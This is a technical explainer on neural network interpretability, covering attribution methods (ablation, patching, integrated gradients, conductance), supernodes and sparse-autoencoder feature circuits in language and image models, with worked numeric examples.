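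Sparsity keeps rare features but leaves some of the layer unexplained. The Haiku dictionary had a normalised reconstruction error of 21.7%. Feature splitting may also cause different features to activate each time the same general idea comes up. Someone who has learned the ten groups in a concept bank can use them for the next image of that class, whereas a new prompt to a language model may activate hundreds of unfamiliar features.

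A set of concepts can be both small and sparse. NMF doesn't allow negative numbers, which tends to make many strengths zero, so its groups are often sparse. Short lists for each class can also add up to a long list overall. Ten concepts for each of the 1,000 classes in ImageNet, the standard set of labelled photographs, would make 10,000, far more than the 2,048 channels in ResNet50's last hidden layer.

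### Grouping features by hand

Even a few hundred active features per token are too many to interpret individually when a prompt has several tokens. Researchers who study attribution graphs first prune the less influential features, then group related features that remain into "supernodes", each of which they treat as a single unit.

Ameisen and colleagues give the example of a model prompted to complete an acronym for "The National Digital Analytics Group". Three features respond to the word "digital" in different contexts and with different capitalisation. The acronym depends only on the word beginning with D, and all three features support the same later features, so the researchers combine them.

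Depending on the prompt, the researchers may group features that respond to similar text, have similar effects or have similar connections. They generally want the features in a group, or supernode, to support one another and to push later features in the same direction. Their supernode for Michael Jordan includes one feature because it is active on his name, although it responds more strongly to the word "synergy". They tried automatic clustering, but no method produced all the groupings they needed.

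In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) use supernodes to explain how Haiku completes "the capital of the state containing Dallas is" with "Austin". Their diagram has groups such as "Dallas", "Texas", "capital" and "say Austin". They describe such diagrams as "highly distilled and subjectively determined simplifications". However, they choose the groups before testing the effect of suppressing them, so they can't adjust a group to fit the result.

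The work is slow, taking one to two researcher-hours per graph according to *LLMs Can Annotate Attribution Graphs* (Patel, Zhang and Hu, 2026). It also leaves out much of the influence running from the input to the output. *Automatically Interpreting Attribution Graphs via Probe Prompting* (Birardi and Paulo, 2025) examined a hand-made graph of the Dallas prompt for Gemma-2-2B, a small model from Google. Only 30% of the influence passes through the graph's 21 features, which are grouped into five supernodes. The paper's automatic method, which groups features by their responses to a few related prompts, kept 458 features in eight supernodes and raised this share to 53%.

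The smaller set still changed the model's answer almost as often. Birardi and Paulo took prompts about the other 49 states, suppressed the features for the original state and strengthened those from the Dallas graph. The model switched to "Austin" in 38 cases with the hand-picked features and 40 with the automatic ones, but in none with random features. A supernode can therefore capture something the model uses even if the surrounding diagram omits most of the computation.

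Automatic grouping has become much cheaper. Patel and colleagues gave a language model short descriptions of the features and asked it to sort them, for roughly 5 to 60 cents per graph. On 100 questions like the Dallas one, it found a group for the intermediate state or country in 97. Automatic and human groups of similar size scored almost the same (81.7% and 81.8%) on a test of how well a language model could use a group's description to pick out text that activates its members. In arithmetic, however, the automatic labels were too coarse to show the known structure of the computation.

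*ADAG* (Arora, Wu and colleagues, 2026) groups units by the input tokens that drive them and the outputs they affect, instead of by their descriptions. It tries to separate units with opposite effects, because a group containing one unit that raises the score of "Austin" and another that lowers it could seem to do nothing. The researchers still have to choose the number of groups by hand, which determines how much detail is kept.

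A supernode is usually made for one input, like the 2018 groups for a single photograph. Ameisen and colleagues point out that this makes it hard to tell whether a mechanism found on one prompt also operates on another.

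## What it means for one hidden layer to contribute to another

An arrow from "Texas" to "say Austin" in a diagram of Haiku's computation stands for a number, the attribution. Researchers can calculate that number in several ways, and the results differ even in a tiny network. Suppose a later feature adds two earlier features, u₁ and u₂, subtracts 2 and applies ReLU:

later feature = ReLU(u₁ + u₂ − 2)

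On some input, u₁ is 2 and u₂ is 1, so the later feature is 1. The problem is how to divide that 1 between u₁ and u₂.

### Removing or replacing a feature

The most direct measure of a feature's contribution is ablation, which sets the feature to zero, reruns the rest of the network and records how far the later feature's value falls. Suppose two earlier features, u₁ = 2 and u₂ = 1, feed into a later feature whose value is max(0, u₁ + u₂ − 2) = 1. Removing u₁ changes the sum to 1 − 2 = −1, and removing u₂ changes it to 2 − 2 = 0, so the later feature drops to 0 in both cases. Each earlier feature therefore gets a credit of 1. The credits add up to 2, although the later feature's value was only 1, because removing either earlier feature is enough to switch it off.

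Zero is not always a sensible reference. In *How to use and interpret activation patching*, Heimersheim and Nanda (2024) consider it slightly more principled to set a unit to its average over a dataset, which is called mean ablation. If u₁ averaged 1.5, mean ablation would lower the later feature only to 0.5, and the credit for u₁ would be 0.5 instead of 1.

Activation patching takes the replacement value from a second input. To find where a model represents the landmark in "The Colosseum is in", researchers can save an activation from a run on "The Louvre is in" and insert it into the Colosseum run. If "Paris" becomes more likely relative to "Rome", the activation carried information about the landmark. Patching can't find components that handle what the prompts share, such as the English language. In the small example, if u₁ is 0 on the second input and u₂ is still 1, u₁ gets a credit of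 1 and u₂ gets 0, although the later feature requires both.

The result also depends on the direction of the patch. Suppose u₁ and u₂ are both 0 on the second input. Copying either zero into the original run switches the later feature off, so both features are necessary. But copying u₁ = 2 into the second run gives ReLU(2 + 0 − 2) = 0, and copying u₂ = 1 also gives 0, so neither is sufficient on its own. Heimersheim and Nanda compare this to an AND gate. In an OR gate, restoring either component is enough, and removing just one has no effect. A researcher who patches in only one direction can therefore miss components that matter.

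### Gradients

Ablation and patching need a separate run for every feature. Activation times gradient, the method used in *The Building Blocks of Interpretability*, covers a whole layer with one forward and one backward pass. In the example, the sum is above the threshold, so a slight increase in either feature raises the later feature by the same amount. Both gradients are therefore 1, and the attributions are 2 and 1. They add up to 3 because the method doesn't assign the −2 to either feature.

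The method can also give too little credit where a function is flat. *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* (Sundararajan, Taly and Yan, 2017) gives the example of 1 − ReLU(1 − x), which rises from 0 to 1 as x goes from 0 to 1 and then stays at 1. At x = 2 the gradient is zero, so x gets no credit, even though the change in x caused the entire rise.

Their alternative, integrated gradients, collects gradients along the whole way from a baseline to the actual values. For a function f, a baseline u′ and actual values u, the attribution of feature i is

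IGᵢ = (uᵢ − uᵢ′) × ∫₀¹ ∂f(u′ + α(u − u′))/∂uᵢ dα

The integral is the average gradient along the straight line between the two points. With a baseline of zero, the example's features grow together from (0, 0) to (2, 1), and the sum inside the ReLU is 3α − 2. This sum is negative until α reaches 2/3, so the gradient is 0 for the first two thirds of the line and 1 for the last third. The average gradient is therefore 1/3, and the attributions are 2/3 and 1/3.

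These add up to exactly 1. Attributions from integrated gradients always sum to the difference between the function's value at the input and its value at the baseline, a property called completeness. The method takes more computation, which Sundararajan and colleagues estimate at 20 to 300 gradient calculations per input.

### Path dependence

Completeness determines the total of the contributions but not how that total is divided between the features. Instead of increasing both features together, one could add u₁ in full and then u₂. Adding u₁ brings the sum to 0 and the later feature stays off, so u₁ receives no credit and u₂ receives all of it, which is 1. In the opposite order, u₁ receives all the credit.

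| Measure | Credit for u₁ | Credit for u₂ | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Activation times gradient | 2 | 1 | 3 |
| Ablation to zero | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| Integrated gradients from zero | 2/3 | 1/3 | 1 |
| Adding u₁, then u₂ | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Adding u₂, then u₁ | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Average of the two orders | 1/2 | 1/2 | 1 |

An attribution is path-dependent when the credit changes with the route from the baseline to the input, as it does here. The threshold causes this because neither feature can cross it alone. Without the ReLU, the later feature would be u₁ + u₂ − 2, its gradients would be the same everywhere, and every row of the table would contain 2 and 1.

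Sundararajan and colleagues argue for the straight line because, among methods that follow a single path, only integrated gradients always gives equal credit to two inputs that play interchangeable roles and have equal values. Averaging over all orders, known in economics as the Shapley method, also does this but can give a different answer. For example, if the output is the smaller of two inputs, with values 1 and 3 and baselines of zero, integrated gradients assigns all the credit to the input with value 1, while averaging over orders splits it evenly. Sundararajan and colleagues call a preference between the two results "somewhat subjective". A better algorithm wouldn't settle the choice, because the features produce the effect jointly and there is no unique way to divide it.

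### Conductance

Integrated gradients were designed for a network's inputs. Hidden features can't vary freely, because the input determines all of them. Dhamdhere, Sundararajan and Yan (2018), in *How Important Is a Neuron?*, therefore move the input from a baseline to its actual value and measure how much of the resulting attribution flows through each hidden unit. They call this quantity conductance. For a hidden unit y, an input x with baseline x′, and an output F, it is

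conductance of y = Σᵢ (xᵢ − xᵢ′) × ∫₀¹ (∂F/∂y) (∂y/∂xᵢ) dα

Shrikumar, Su and Kundaje (2018), in *Computationally Efficient Measures of Internal Neuron Importance*, used the chain rule to reduce this to a simpler form:

conductance of y = ∫₀¹ (∂F/∂y) (dy/dα) dα

Conductance is integrated gradients applied to the hidden layer, along the usually curved path that the hidden activations trace as the input changes. It is complete at every hidden layer, meaning that the credits of the layer's units sum to the change in the output.

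The curve can give very different attributions from the straight line through the hidden layer. Suppose the network has a single input x, which goes from 0 to 3, and the layer below computes u₁ as the smaller of x and 2, and u₂ as ReLU(x − 2). At x = 3 the features again have the values 2 and 1. But the later feature rises only after x passes 2, when only u₂ is changing. The conductances of u₁ and u₂ are 0 and 1, whereas the straight line gives 2/3 and 1/3. Conductance therefore depends on the layers below the features as well as those above. The straight line seems the better choice for the narrower question of how a later layer uses the activations it receives.

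Experiments don't clearly favour the more elaborate measures. Dhamdhere and colleagues compared several measures with ablation on 100 images, using the Inception image classifier. The correlation with ablation was 0.92 for activation times gradient, 0.79 for conductance and only 0.07 for activation alone. They warn that ablating one channel at a time resembles taking a gradient, which favours activation times gradient. Conductance did better in another test, where they used each measure to pick a few channels and trained small classifiers on them. With five channels, the average accuracy over four tasks was 69% for conductance and 57% for activation times gradient.

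In a small classifier of handwritten digits, Shrikumar and colleagues ablated the 10% of neurons that differed most from their reference values. Their version of conductance predicted the combined effect of the ablations no better than gradient times the difference from the reference, and took about 40 times as long to compute. They caution against assuming the same for other networks.

### Positive and negative, direct and total

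A feature's contribution can be negative even though its activation after ReLU never is. Suppose a third feature, u₃, feeds the later one with a weight of −1. If u₃ is 0.5, the later feature falls from 1 to 0.5, and activation times gradient gives u₃ an attribution of −0.5. If u₃ is 2, the sum becomes −1 and the later feature switches off. All the gradients are then zero, so u₃'s attribution is zero even though it suppresses the later feature. Integrated gradients from zero also give an attribution of zero, because the sum stays negative all along the line. Ablating u₃ would reveal the suppression, since the later feature would return to 1.

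A feature can also act through other features. Suppose u₂ lies in a layer between u₁ and the later feature, and is always half of u₁. Lowering u₁ from 2 to 1.8 while holding u₂ at 1 reduces the later feature by 0.2, which is the direct effect. If u₂ changes with u₁, it falls to 0.9 and the later feature falls by 0.3, which is the total effect. The difference of 0.1 is the indirect effect through u₂.

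In a transformer, the residual stream makes direct effects easy to isolate. *Dissecting Persona-Driven Reasoning in Language Models via Activation Patching* (2025) describes measuring a component's direct effect on the output by replacing its contribution to the stream just before the final normalisation, so that the change doesn't affect any later layer. For effects between two internal components, Heimersheim and Nanda recommend path patching, in which the changed activation reaches only the chosen target.

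The total effect can also be smaller than the direct one. *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models* (2024) examines how later components compensate when researchers ablate an attention head. It measures this self-repair as the change in the output score minus the change in the head's direct effect. Heimersheim and Nanda cite a case in which backup components compensated for about 70% of the drop. At that rate, ablating a head that directly added 1 to a score would lower the score by only 0.3. Both figures are correct, since the direct effect measures what the head supplied on that run and the total effect measures how much worse the model does without it.

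### From one dictionary to the next

When each layer has a dictionary, the gradients of later features with respect to earlier ones pass through the earlier decoder, the network between the layers, and the later encoder. Li (2026), in *Sparse Autoencoder Attribution Graphs Are Decided at the Margin*, writes these gradients as a product of three matrices.

Suppose the strength of earlier feature i rises by a small amount ε. The decoder adds that much of the feature's direction dᵢ, so the earlier activation vector changes by ε dᵢ. The block between the layers turns this into a change of ε J dᵢ. Here J is the Jacobian, the table of gradients of every later activation with respect to every earlier one. The later encoder multiplies this by eⱼ, its row of weights for feature j, so the feature's score before selection changes by ε eⱼ J dᵢ. Dividing by ε gives the virtual weight from feature i to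 feature j:

Wⱼᵢ = eⱼ J dᵢ, or for all pairs at once, W = E J D

Multiplying Wⱼᵢ by the strength of feature i gives activation times gradient for the pair, measured on the encoder score.

The running example fits this form if each layer has two neurons, with d₁ = (1, 0), d₂ = (0, 1) and eⱼ = (1, 0), and the block adds the second activation to the first and leaves the second unchanged. Both virtual weights are then 1. With strengths of 2 and 1 and an encoder bias of −2, the score is 2 + 1 − 2 = 1.

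For real dictionaries, W is huge. Li uses SAEs with 32,768 features per layer for the small language model Pythia-70M, so W has more than a billion entries. But only 16 features are active in each layer at one token position, so only 256 entries connect active features. *Jacobian Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) uses this sparsity to reduce the computation needed for the matrix.

Li proves that W predicts the later encoder scores exactly if the block is affine along the intervention, meaning that it acts as a linear function plus a constant along the whole path from the original activation to the altered one. The strengths of the later features also depend on the rule that selects which features are active. In five public pairs of TopK SAEs, zeroing one earlier feature changed the set of active later features in 74–89% of cases.

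Even when W is accurate, it generally describes only one input. *How to track your tangent space* (2026) points out that the Jacobian at a given point depends on the context as well as the weights. *Equivalent Linear Mappings of Large Language Models* (2025) finds, for each input sequence, a linear map that reproduces the language model's output, but the map is extremely different a short distance away in the space of input embeddings. A linear account can therefore match what the model computed on one prompt but mispredict the effect of changing that prompt.

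### The near-linearity argument of 2018

*The Building Blocks of Interpretability* takes up the worry that attribution might be flawed in principle, because an output can depend on nonlinear interactions that no division of credit captures. Its defence, with one unstated step filled in, runs as follows:

1. The mapping between adjacent layers is simple and "essentially linear".
2. If a mapping is linear, the path makes no difference to the attribution.
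3. Attribution between adjacent layers is therefore on firm ground, apart from technicalities about correlated inputs.
4. Between more distant layers, attribution from high-level features to the output is, in the team's experience, much more consistent than attribution to the input.
5. Path dependence is therefore not a dominating concern there either.

If the network above a layer is linear along the integration path, integrated gradients for that layer's hidden units reduce to activation times gradient. Melander, Alaoui and colleagues (2026) derive this result in *Causal Interpretation of Neural Network Computations with Contribution Decomposition*.

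The claim about adjacent layers is weaker than it sounds, even for image networks. The running example is a single step between adjacent layers, a weighted sum followed by ReLU, and it produced six different divisions of credit. These are identical for the sum and differ only for the value after ReLU. The difference depends on whether the threshold lies between the baseline and the actual value. If u₁ had a baseline of 1.5 and u₂ a baseline of 1, the later feature would stay on throughout, and all the measures that compare the input with this baseline would give 0.5 and 0. Attribution between adjacent layers is therefore safer for small changes than for removing a feature completely. GoogLeNet also has max pooling, which passes on only the largest value in each area. The article reports that this made the gradients so noisy that the team modified them for its maps.

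In a linear network, each feature's effect is well defined. But if two features always occur together, an attribution to one of them describes a situation that never arises.

### Attention, normalisation and MLPs

A transformer block is more complex than a convolution and a ReLU, though it can look more linear. In *Your Transformer is Secretly Linear*, Razzhigaev, Mikhalchuk and colleagues (2024) compared the activations of successive layers and found a nearly perfect linear relationship, with a similarity score of 0.99. Much of this linearity comes from the residual stream, to which each layer adds comparatively little. Linearity fell when they left out the part carried over from the previous layer. *Jump to Conclusions* (2023) nevertheless reports more linear structure than the residual connection alone can explain. The carried-over part is easy to handle in attribution, so the difficulty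 lies in what attention, normalisation and the MLP add to it.

An attention head multiplies the information it copies from a token by an attention weight, and both can depend on earlier features. If the weight is 0.5 and the information has strength 4, the head writes 2. Activation times gradient credits 2 to each factor, for a total of 4. Integrated gradients from zero credit 1 to each, and adding the factors one at a time credits the full 2 to whichever is added last. Credit depends on the path here, as in the ReLU example, even though multiplication has no threshold.

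Normalisation makes features interact even when their directions are perpendicular. In simplified form, it divides the stream by its length. If the stream consists of two perpendicular features with strengths 3 and 4, its length is 5, and the first feature has a strength of 0.6 after normalisation. Removing the second feature would raise this to 1. Activation times gradient attributes about +0.38 of the first feature's normalised strength to the first feature and −0.38 to the second. These sum to zero rather than 0.6 because scaling the whole stream up or down leaves the normalised result unchanged. Attribution graphs usually avoid both problems by holding attention weights and normalisation factors fixed at their values for the given prompt, but this leaves unexplained where those values came from.

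MLP blocks vary widely in how closely a linear map can approximate them. Whipp (2026), in *How Linear Is a Transformer Feed-Forward Block?*, fitted the best possible linear map to each MLP in three small language models and measured how much of the variation in the block's output it explained. In GPT-2 the share was 99.6% for the third block and 22% for the ninth. GPT-2 and Pythia-160M have the same width, depth and activation function, but the share for the second block was 95% in GPT-2 and 45% in Pythia, so these architectural features don't determine it. Replacing that block with the linear map raised perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts text, by 1.1 in GPT-2 and by 63 in Pythia. High percentages can mislead, because a few output coordinates with very large variance can dominate them.

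Balogh (2026), in *Half the Nonlinearity Is Wasted*, made similar replacements in six models and found that most raised perplexity only slightly. In GPT-2 Large, replacing any single layer raised perplexity by at most 3.7%. In Pythia-2.8B, replacing a middle layer usually raised it by less than 4%, but replacing the first layer raised it by 513%. The need for nonlinearity also depended on context. In GPT-2 Medium, token properties such as frequency and part of speech explained at most 1.3% of the variation in that need at the three layers tested, so researchers can't tell from a word alone whether a linear approximation will be adequate there.

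These studies fit one linear map to many tokens, whereas attribution needs the block to be nearly linear only along one intervention on one input. Li's results on Pythia-70M test this more directly. When one feature was zeroed, predictions from the Jacobian had a median error of 12% after accounting for changes in which features were active. In a proof, Li attributes this remaining error to the curvature of the block. The test held other token positions fixed, so it doesn't cover effects that travel between tokens. For single features in adjacent layers of a small model, the 2018 assumption is a reasonable approximation. MLPs differ so much that extending it to other blocks would require a similar check.

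### From hidden features to the output

The 2018 article claims that high-level features produce more consistent attributions than pixels, but gives no measurements to support this. The claim is easy to justify near the end of an image classifier, because all the measures agree at the last hidden layer if a linear map connects it to the class scores. At earlier layers, agreement depends on how much nonlinear computation remains before the class scores.

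In language models, attribution methods can disagree even when they start from hidden units. Li and Subramani (2026), in *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?*, scored attention heads and MLP blocks in five models using EAP-IG, which averages gradients between a corrupted and a clean prompt, and RelP, which replaces gradients with a signal that conserves attribution from layer to layer. The two methods' scores on the same example had an average rank correlation of only 0.36. For a given task, 23% of the components selected by either method were selected by both, whereas EAP-IG's selections for two different tasks overlapped by 56%. The choice of method can therefore alter the result more than the choice of task. The study doesn't refute the 2018 claim, because it scored whole heads and MLP blocks rather than labelled features and made no comparison with input attribution.

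The most detailed recent evidence on image networks comes from Melander and colleagues, who calculated how much hidden units in ResNet50 contributed to the score of its top-ranked class on 50,000 photographs. They used integrated gradients along the path from a baseline image, which makes their measure equivalent to conductance. They summed each channel's contributions over all positions to get one number per channel for each photograph.

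At every layer, fewer channels contributed strongly than were strongly active, so many active channels detect something that has little effect on the answer. Contributions also became more concentrated with depth. In early layers, a channel with large positive contributions at some positions tended to have large negative ones at others. This link weakened in later layers, where channels more consistently supported or opposed the answer, a distinction that can't be seen from activations.

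The team then trained sparse autoencoders on the positive contributions and, for comparison, on the activations. Each learned unit, or "mode", is a group of channels that tend to contribute together. Contribution modes matched individual ImageNet classes better than activation modes did, especially in the middle layers. This is partly expected, because each contribution is computed from the score of the class the network chose and so carries information about that choice.

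The ablations are stronger evidence. For the class "black widow", removing the 2% of channels most prominent in the two best-matching modes greatly reduced accuracy on that class and left other classes largely unaffected. Across classes, contribution modes identified the necessary channels more efficiently than activation modes. Keeping only the selected channels could also preserve accuracy on the target class while the network lost accuracy on the others.

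Melander and colleagues repeated the analysis on a vision transformer, where the ablations had less effect overall. Removing an entire MLP or attention layer reduced performance by only about 10%, because the residual stream carries information past it. For the same reason, the contributions of one MLP or attention layer don't add up to the whole output. In the residual stream of the deeper half of the model, removing the channels identified by a class's activation mode reduced performance on other classes more than on the class itself. Some of the units most active for a class may therefore inhibit that class.

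## Attribution between sparse autoencoder features

The virtual weights in W = E J D connect the features of two neighbouring layers. To explain a whole answer, researchers have to follow such connections from the input text to the output and discard those that matter little. *Sparse Feature Circuits* (Marks, Rager and colleagues, 2024) did this for SAE features in language models. A circuit is a small part of a network that accounts for one behaviour, and a sparse feature circuit is a circuit whose parts are SAE features.

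### Building a sparse feature circuit

The method needs a trained SAE for the attention output, the MLP output and the residual stream of every layer. The researchers insert each SAE into the model and keep its error, the part of the activation that the SAE doesn't reconstruct. The reconstruction and the error add up to the original activation, so the model's output doesn't change. Features and errors are now separate variables in the computation, and each becomes a node in the circuit. In Pythia-70M, the errors made up 1–15% of the variance.

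The researchers then choose a behaviour and a number, m, that measures it. For the pair of inputs "The teacher" and "The teachers", m could be the log-probability of "are" minus that of "is". A node's score estimates how much m would change under activation patching, which replaces the node's value on the first input with its value on the second. The score is the change in the node's value multiplied by the gradient of m, and computing it for every node takes two forward passes and one backward pass. Marks and colleagues found these estimates accurate except in the earliest parts of the model, where they were too low, so they used integrated gradients with ten steps. If there is no natural second input, the method uses zero as each node's replacement value.

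An edge's score estimates how much an earlier node affects m through one later node. Suppose a "plural noun" feature rises from 0 to 2 between the two inputs, each unit of it raises a "plural verb" feature by 0.5, and each unit of that feature raises m by 3. The edge's score is 2 × 0.5 × 3 = 3. If both features are in the residual stream, some of this influence may pass through an MLP feature between them, which has its own edges. If that route accounts for 0.2 of the 0.5, the method subtracts the 0.2 to avoid counting the route twice, which leaves 2 × 0.3 × 3 = 1.8.

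The method averages the scores over many examples and keeps the nodes and edges whose average has an absolute value above a threshold. If all the examples follow one template, the same feature at two token positions counts as two nodes. Otherwise, the method sums each feature's effects over all positions.

In the backward pass, the team treats errors as constants when computing the gradients of features. Each error equals the activation minus the reconstruction, so otherwise raising a feature's strength would raise the reconstruction and lower the error by the same amount, and every feature's gradient would be zero. The team passes gradients for earlier nodes straight through the SAE.

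### Subject-verb agreement

The main experiments are on subject-verb agreement, in prompts such as "The secretaries near the cars", where the verb has to match "secretaries". The 2024 paper covers Pythia-70M, and Marks and colleagues added Gemma-2-2B in the version published in 2025.

To test a circuit, they set every node outside it to its average value and measured how much of the behaviour survived:

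faithfulness = (m with only the circuit − m with nothing) / (m with the full model − m with nothing)

"Nothing" here means that every node is at its average. If the full model scores 4, the circuit alone scores 2.5 and the averaged model scores 1, the faithfulness is (2.5 − 1)/(4 − 1) = 0.5.

About 100 nodes of the feature circuit explained most of the behaviour in Pythia, and about 500 did in Gemma. Explaining half of the behaviour with neurons took around 1,500 in Pythia and 50,000 in Gemma. Ablating only a few nodes of the feature circuit eliminated the behaviour, whereas eliminating it by ablating neurons took hundreds in Pythia and thousands in Gemma.

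The comparison favours features over neurons regardless of the features' quality, because the feature circuits also include error nodes. An error node has no label, and because it is a whole vector, it can carry far more information than a neuron. Removing the error nodes of the residual stream made the circuits perform much worse. The tests skip the first third of each circuit, because early nodes mostly respond to particular words and the test sentences used different words.

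The researchers raised the threshold to get a circuit small enough to label by hand. For sentences such as "The girls that the teacher sees have", this left 86 nodes in Pythia and 223 in Gemma. Both circuits detect whether the subject is singular or plural and then promote matching verbs. A second pathway uses features for the start and end of the clause to carry the subject's number past "the teacher". Gemma also has features that track the main noun's number until its phrase ends. The account is plausible, but each circuit has a faithfulness of only 0.21, so about four fifths of the behaviour depends on nodes that the circuit omits.

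### Editing a classifier with SHIFT

The same paper used circuits to correct a classifier. The researchers trained it to tell professors from nurses by their biographies, but every professor in the training data was a man and every nurse a woman, so it could not learn whether profession or gender mattered. Their method, SHIFT, finds the classifier's circuit, has a person read the label or examples for each feature, and ablates the features the person judges irrelevant to the task. In Pythia the person rejected 55 of 67 features, and in Gemma 43 of 46.

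The researchers then tested the classifiers on equal numbers of male and female professors and nurses. In the table, "gender" is how often the prediction matches the person's gender, so 50% is ideal. "Worst group" is the lowest accuracy among the four groups.

| Classifier | Profession, Pythia | Profession, Gemma | Gender, Pythia | Gender, Gemma | Worst group, Pythia | Worst group, Gemma |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
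| Original | 61.9% | 67.7% | 87.4% | 81.9% | 24.4% | 18.2% |
| SHIFT | 88.5% | 76.0% | 54.0% | 51.5% | 76.0% | 50.0% |
| SHIFT, then retraining | 93.1% | 95.0% | 52.0% | 52.4% | 89.0% | 92.9% |
| Trained on balanced data | 93.0% | 95.0% | 49.4% | 50.6% | 91.9% | 93.1% |

The retraining used the same biased biographies, yet the bias did not return. Ablating random features had almost no effect. Ablating neurons worked poorly even when the researchers used the balanced data to choose them, because the neurons that encoded gender also helped to identify the profession. On Gemma, however, SHIFT before retraining did worse than an existing method based on concept vectors, scoring 50.0% on the worst group compared with 86.7%.

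SHIFT is good evidence that the node scores and labels can be useful together. It provides little evidence about the edges, because the person judges each feature separately and the edit doesn't depend on how the features are connected.

Marks and colleagues also clustered text to find thousands of behaviours in Pythia, and automatically produced circuits for them. One cluster contains sequences that count upwards. Its circuit includes a feature that recognises a pattern such as "A3 … A" and copies the 3, and other features that turn a number into its successor. They describe evaluating these circuits as an open problem.

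### Why edges through an MLP are hard to interpret

An SAE feature is a direction, and a direction usually affects many of an MLP block's neurons at once. Whether each neuron responds depends on everything else in the input. Suppose a feature of strength f feeds two neurons, and a later feature's score is the first neuron minus the second:

score = ReLU(f + a) − ReLU(f + b)

Here a and b come from other features. With f = 1, a = 2 and b = −3, only the first neuron is on, so raising f raises the score and the virtual weight is +1. If f stays at 1 but a = −3 and b = 2, only the second neuron is on, and the weight is −1. If both neurons are on, the weight is 0. The same pair of features can therefore have a positive edge on one prompt, a negative edge on another and no edge on a third.

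An earlier feature can affect a later one slightly through each of the thousands of neurons in a real block, so few pairs of features are completely unconnected. In *Automatically Identifying Local and Global Circuits with Linear Computation Graphs*, Ge, Zhu and colleagues (2024) identify this combination of density and nonlinearity as the obstacle to sparse attribution. In their view, one can only approximate the connections through an MLP for small changes around a given input.

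For some features, a linear approximation of the MLP may be enough for attribution. In an informal experiment on Pythia-70M, a linear map from the features before an MLP predicted 78% to 99% of the features after it, depending on the layer, almost as well as a small nonlinear network did. One later feature, for example, was roughly a weighted sum of features for "former", "old" and "young". The cutoff for "almost as well" was arbitrary, and the experiment only measured prediction, so it doesn't establish that the model computes the later features linearly.

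### Linear computation graphs

Ge and colleagues avoid the problem by replacing each MLP with a transcoder trained to predict its output. An earlier feature can then contribute to a later transcoder feature directly through the residual stream, with no MLP neurons in between. This direct contribution is the earlier feature's activation times the dot product of its decoder direction and the later feature's encoder weights. The dot product is the same for every input.

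The method fixes the attention weights at their values for the given prompt, which makes the movement of information between tokens linear as well. It then explains an important attention weight separately, by splitting the underlying score into contributions from pairs of features, one at each of the two tokens.

Each active feature is now a weighted sum of earlier ones, and no step requires a gradient approximation. Credit traced back to the nodes that have no inputs, such as word embeddings, therefore sums exactly to the value being explained. The method prunes during the backward pass. It stops passing credit through a node as soon as the node's score falls below the threshold, so nodes in the final graph get no credit for influence that depends on nodes outside it. On 20 example sentences, this preserved more of the output than pruning afterwards at every graph size tested.

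One example is a feature in GPT-2 Small that is active inside square brackets. In the text "0 0 [1 1 1 [2] 3] 4", an opening-bracket feature contributes 104% of the in-bracket feature's activation at the first "1" and 314% at the "3". Contributions can exceed 100% because closing-bracket features contribute negative amounts, and one bracket has already closed by the "3". On average, 84% of the opening-bracket contribution passes through a single attention head.

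Studying features can also reveal differences that are not visible at the level of whole attention heads. GPT-2 Small predicts "Mary" after both "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave the bag to" and "When John and Mary went to the store, John gave the bag to". The same attention heads are involved in both cases, but Ge and colleagues found that the features were completely different. The model relies on a feature for a name that follows "and" when Mary comes second, and on a feature for the likely main topic of the text when she comes first.

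The edges are exact only for the model with transcoders inserted, so the approximation error comes from the transcoders instead of the edges. The method also removes all error nodes before searching for a circuit, because they are not interpretable. The graph still describes only one input, since a different prompt activates different features and produces different attention weights.

### Missing features and uninformative edges

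Averaging scores over many prompts, as the sparse feature circuits method does, can hide features that matter on only some prompts. A small experiment on Gemma 2B used prompts asking for the first letter of words beginning with E. Two features had average scores over 5,000 prompts about ten times as high as any other feature's, so a sparse circuit would probably consist of those two. But on about 20% of the prompts, a different feature had the highest score.

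The missing features were also hard to find by looking for directions similar to the two main ones. The missing feature had a cosine similarity above 0.025 with either main feature in only 6% of the failures, although nearly a quarter of all features in the dictionary exceeded that threshold. This could be due to feature absorption, where a specific word's feature takes over from the general one, or to backup features that become active when the main ones are off. The experiment didn't distinguish between these explanations.

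The edges can be uninformative even when the nodes make sense. In a forum post, David describes applying the method of Marks and colleagues to GPT-2 Small on five short prompts, hoping for a step-by-step explanation of each prediction. For two prompts, the highest-scoring feature promoted the model's top prediction, which was the closing bracket after "Copyright (C" and "question" after "To be or not to be, that is the". But the strongest edges into these two features came from features with no clear meaning and from one for casual exclamations. The exclamation feature and one of the unclear features appeared in both explanations.

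This was a small test, based on one project's reading of five prompts. It used single prompts, so its attributions include anything that affects the prediction, even general grammar. Comparing a pair such as "teacher" and "teachers" would remove everything the two inputs share. David concludes that SAEs, which describe each layer locally, can't be strung together into full explanations, and that dictionaries spanning several layers are probably necessary. The evidence for the second conclusion is indirect, because it comes from Anthropic's more readable results on a different model.

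### Features that switch on and off

An accurate edge can still predict an intervention's effect poorly, because the intervention may change which features the later SAE selects. Zeroing one feature usually changes the selection in TopK SAEs, and Li found that even a 10% reduction changed the next layer's selection in 19–25% of cases.

Suppose the later SAE keeps the two highest of three scores, and an intervention lowers the score of B by 0.2.

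| Feature | Score before | Score after | Strength before | Strength after | Standard graph's prediction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| B | 3 | 2.8 | 3 | 0 | 2.8 |
| C | 2.9 | 2.9 | 0 | 2.9 | 0 |

C replaces B. The standard attribution graph keeps the original selection, so it predicts only that B will fall by 0.2. The true changes are −3 for B and +2.9 for C. Li divides the length of the error vector by the length of the true change, which gives 4.03/4.17, or 0.97, compared with 1 for predicting no change.

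A feature's margin is the distance its score must move before its selection changes. B is 0.1 above the best inactive feature, so its margin is 0.1. C is 0.1 below the weakest active feature, so its margin is −0.1. A's margin is 2.1, so a change of 0.2 can't deselect it. Li's alternative, the margin graph, adds the predicted change to every feature's score, including those of inactive features, then reapplies TopK. In this example, it gives exactly the right strengths.

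On a pair of public SAEs for layers 3 and 4 of Pythia-70M, re-selecting reduced the median error from 0.739 to 0.121 when one feature was zeroed. The improvement came mostly from updating the cutoff. In a test that also included milder interventions, a graph that tracked every feature but kept the old cutoff had an error of 0.516, compared with 0.033 for the margin graph. Across the five public TopK pairs, 80–90% of the features that the margin graph predicted would become active did.

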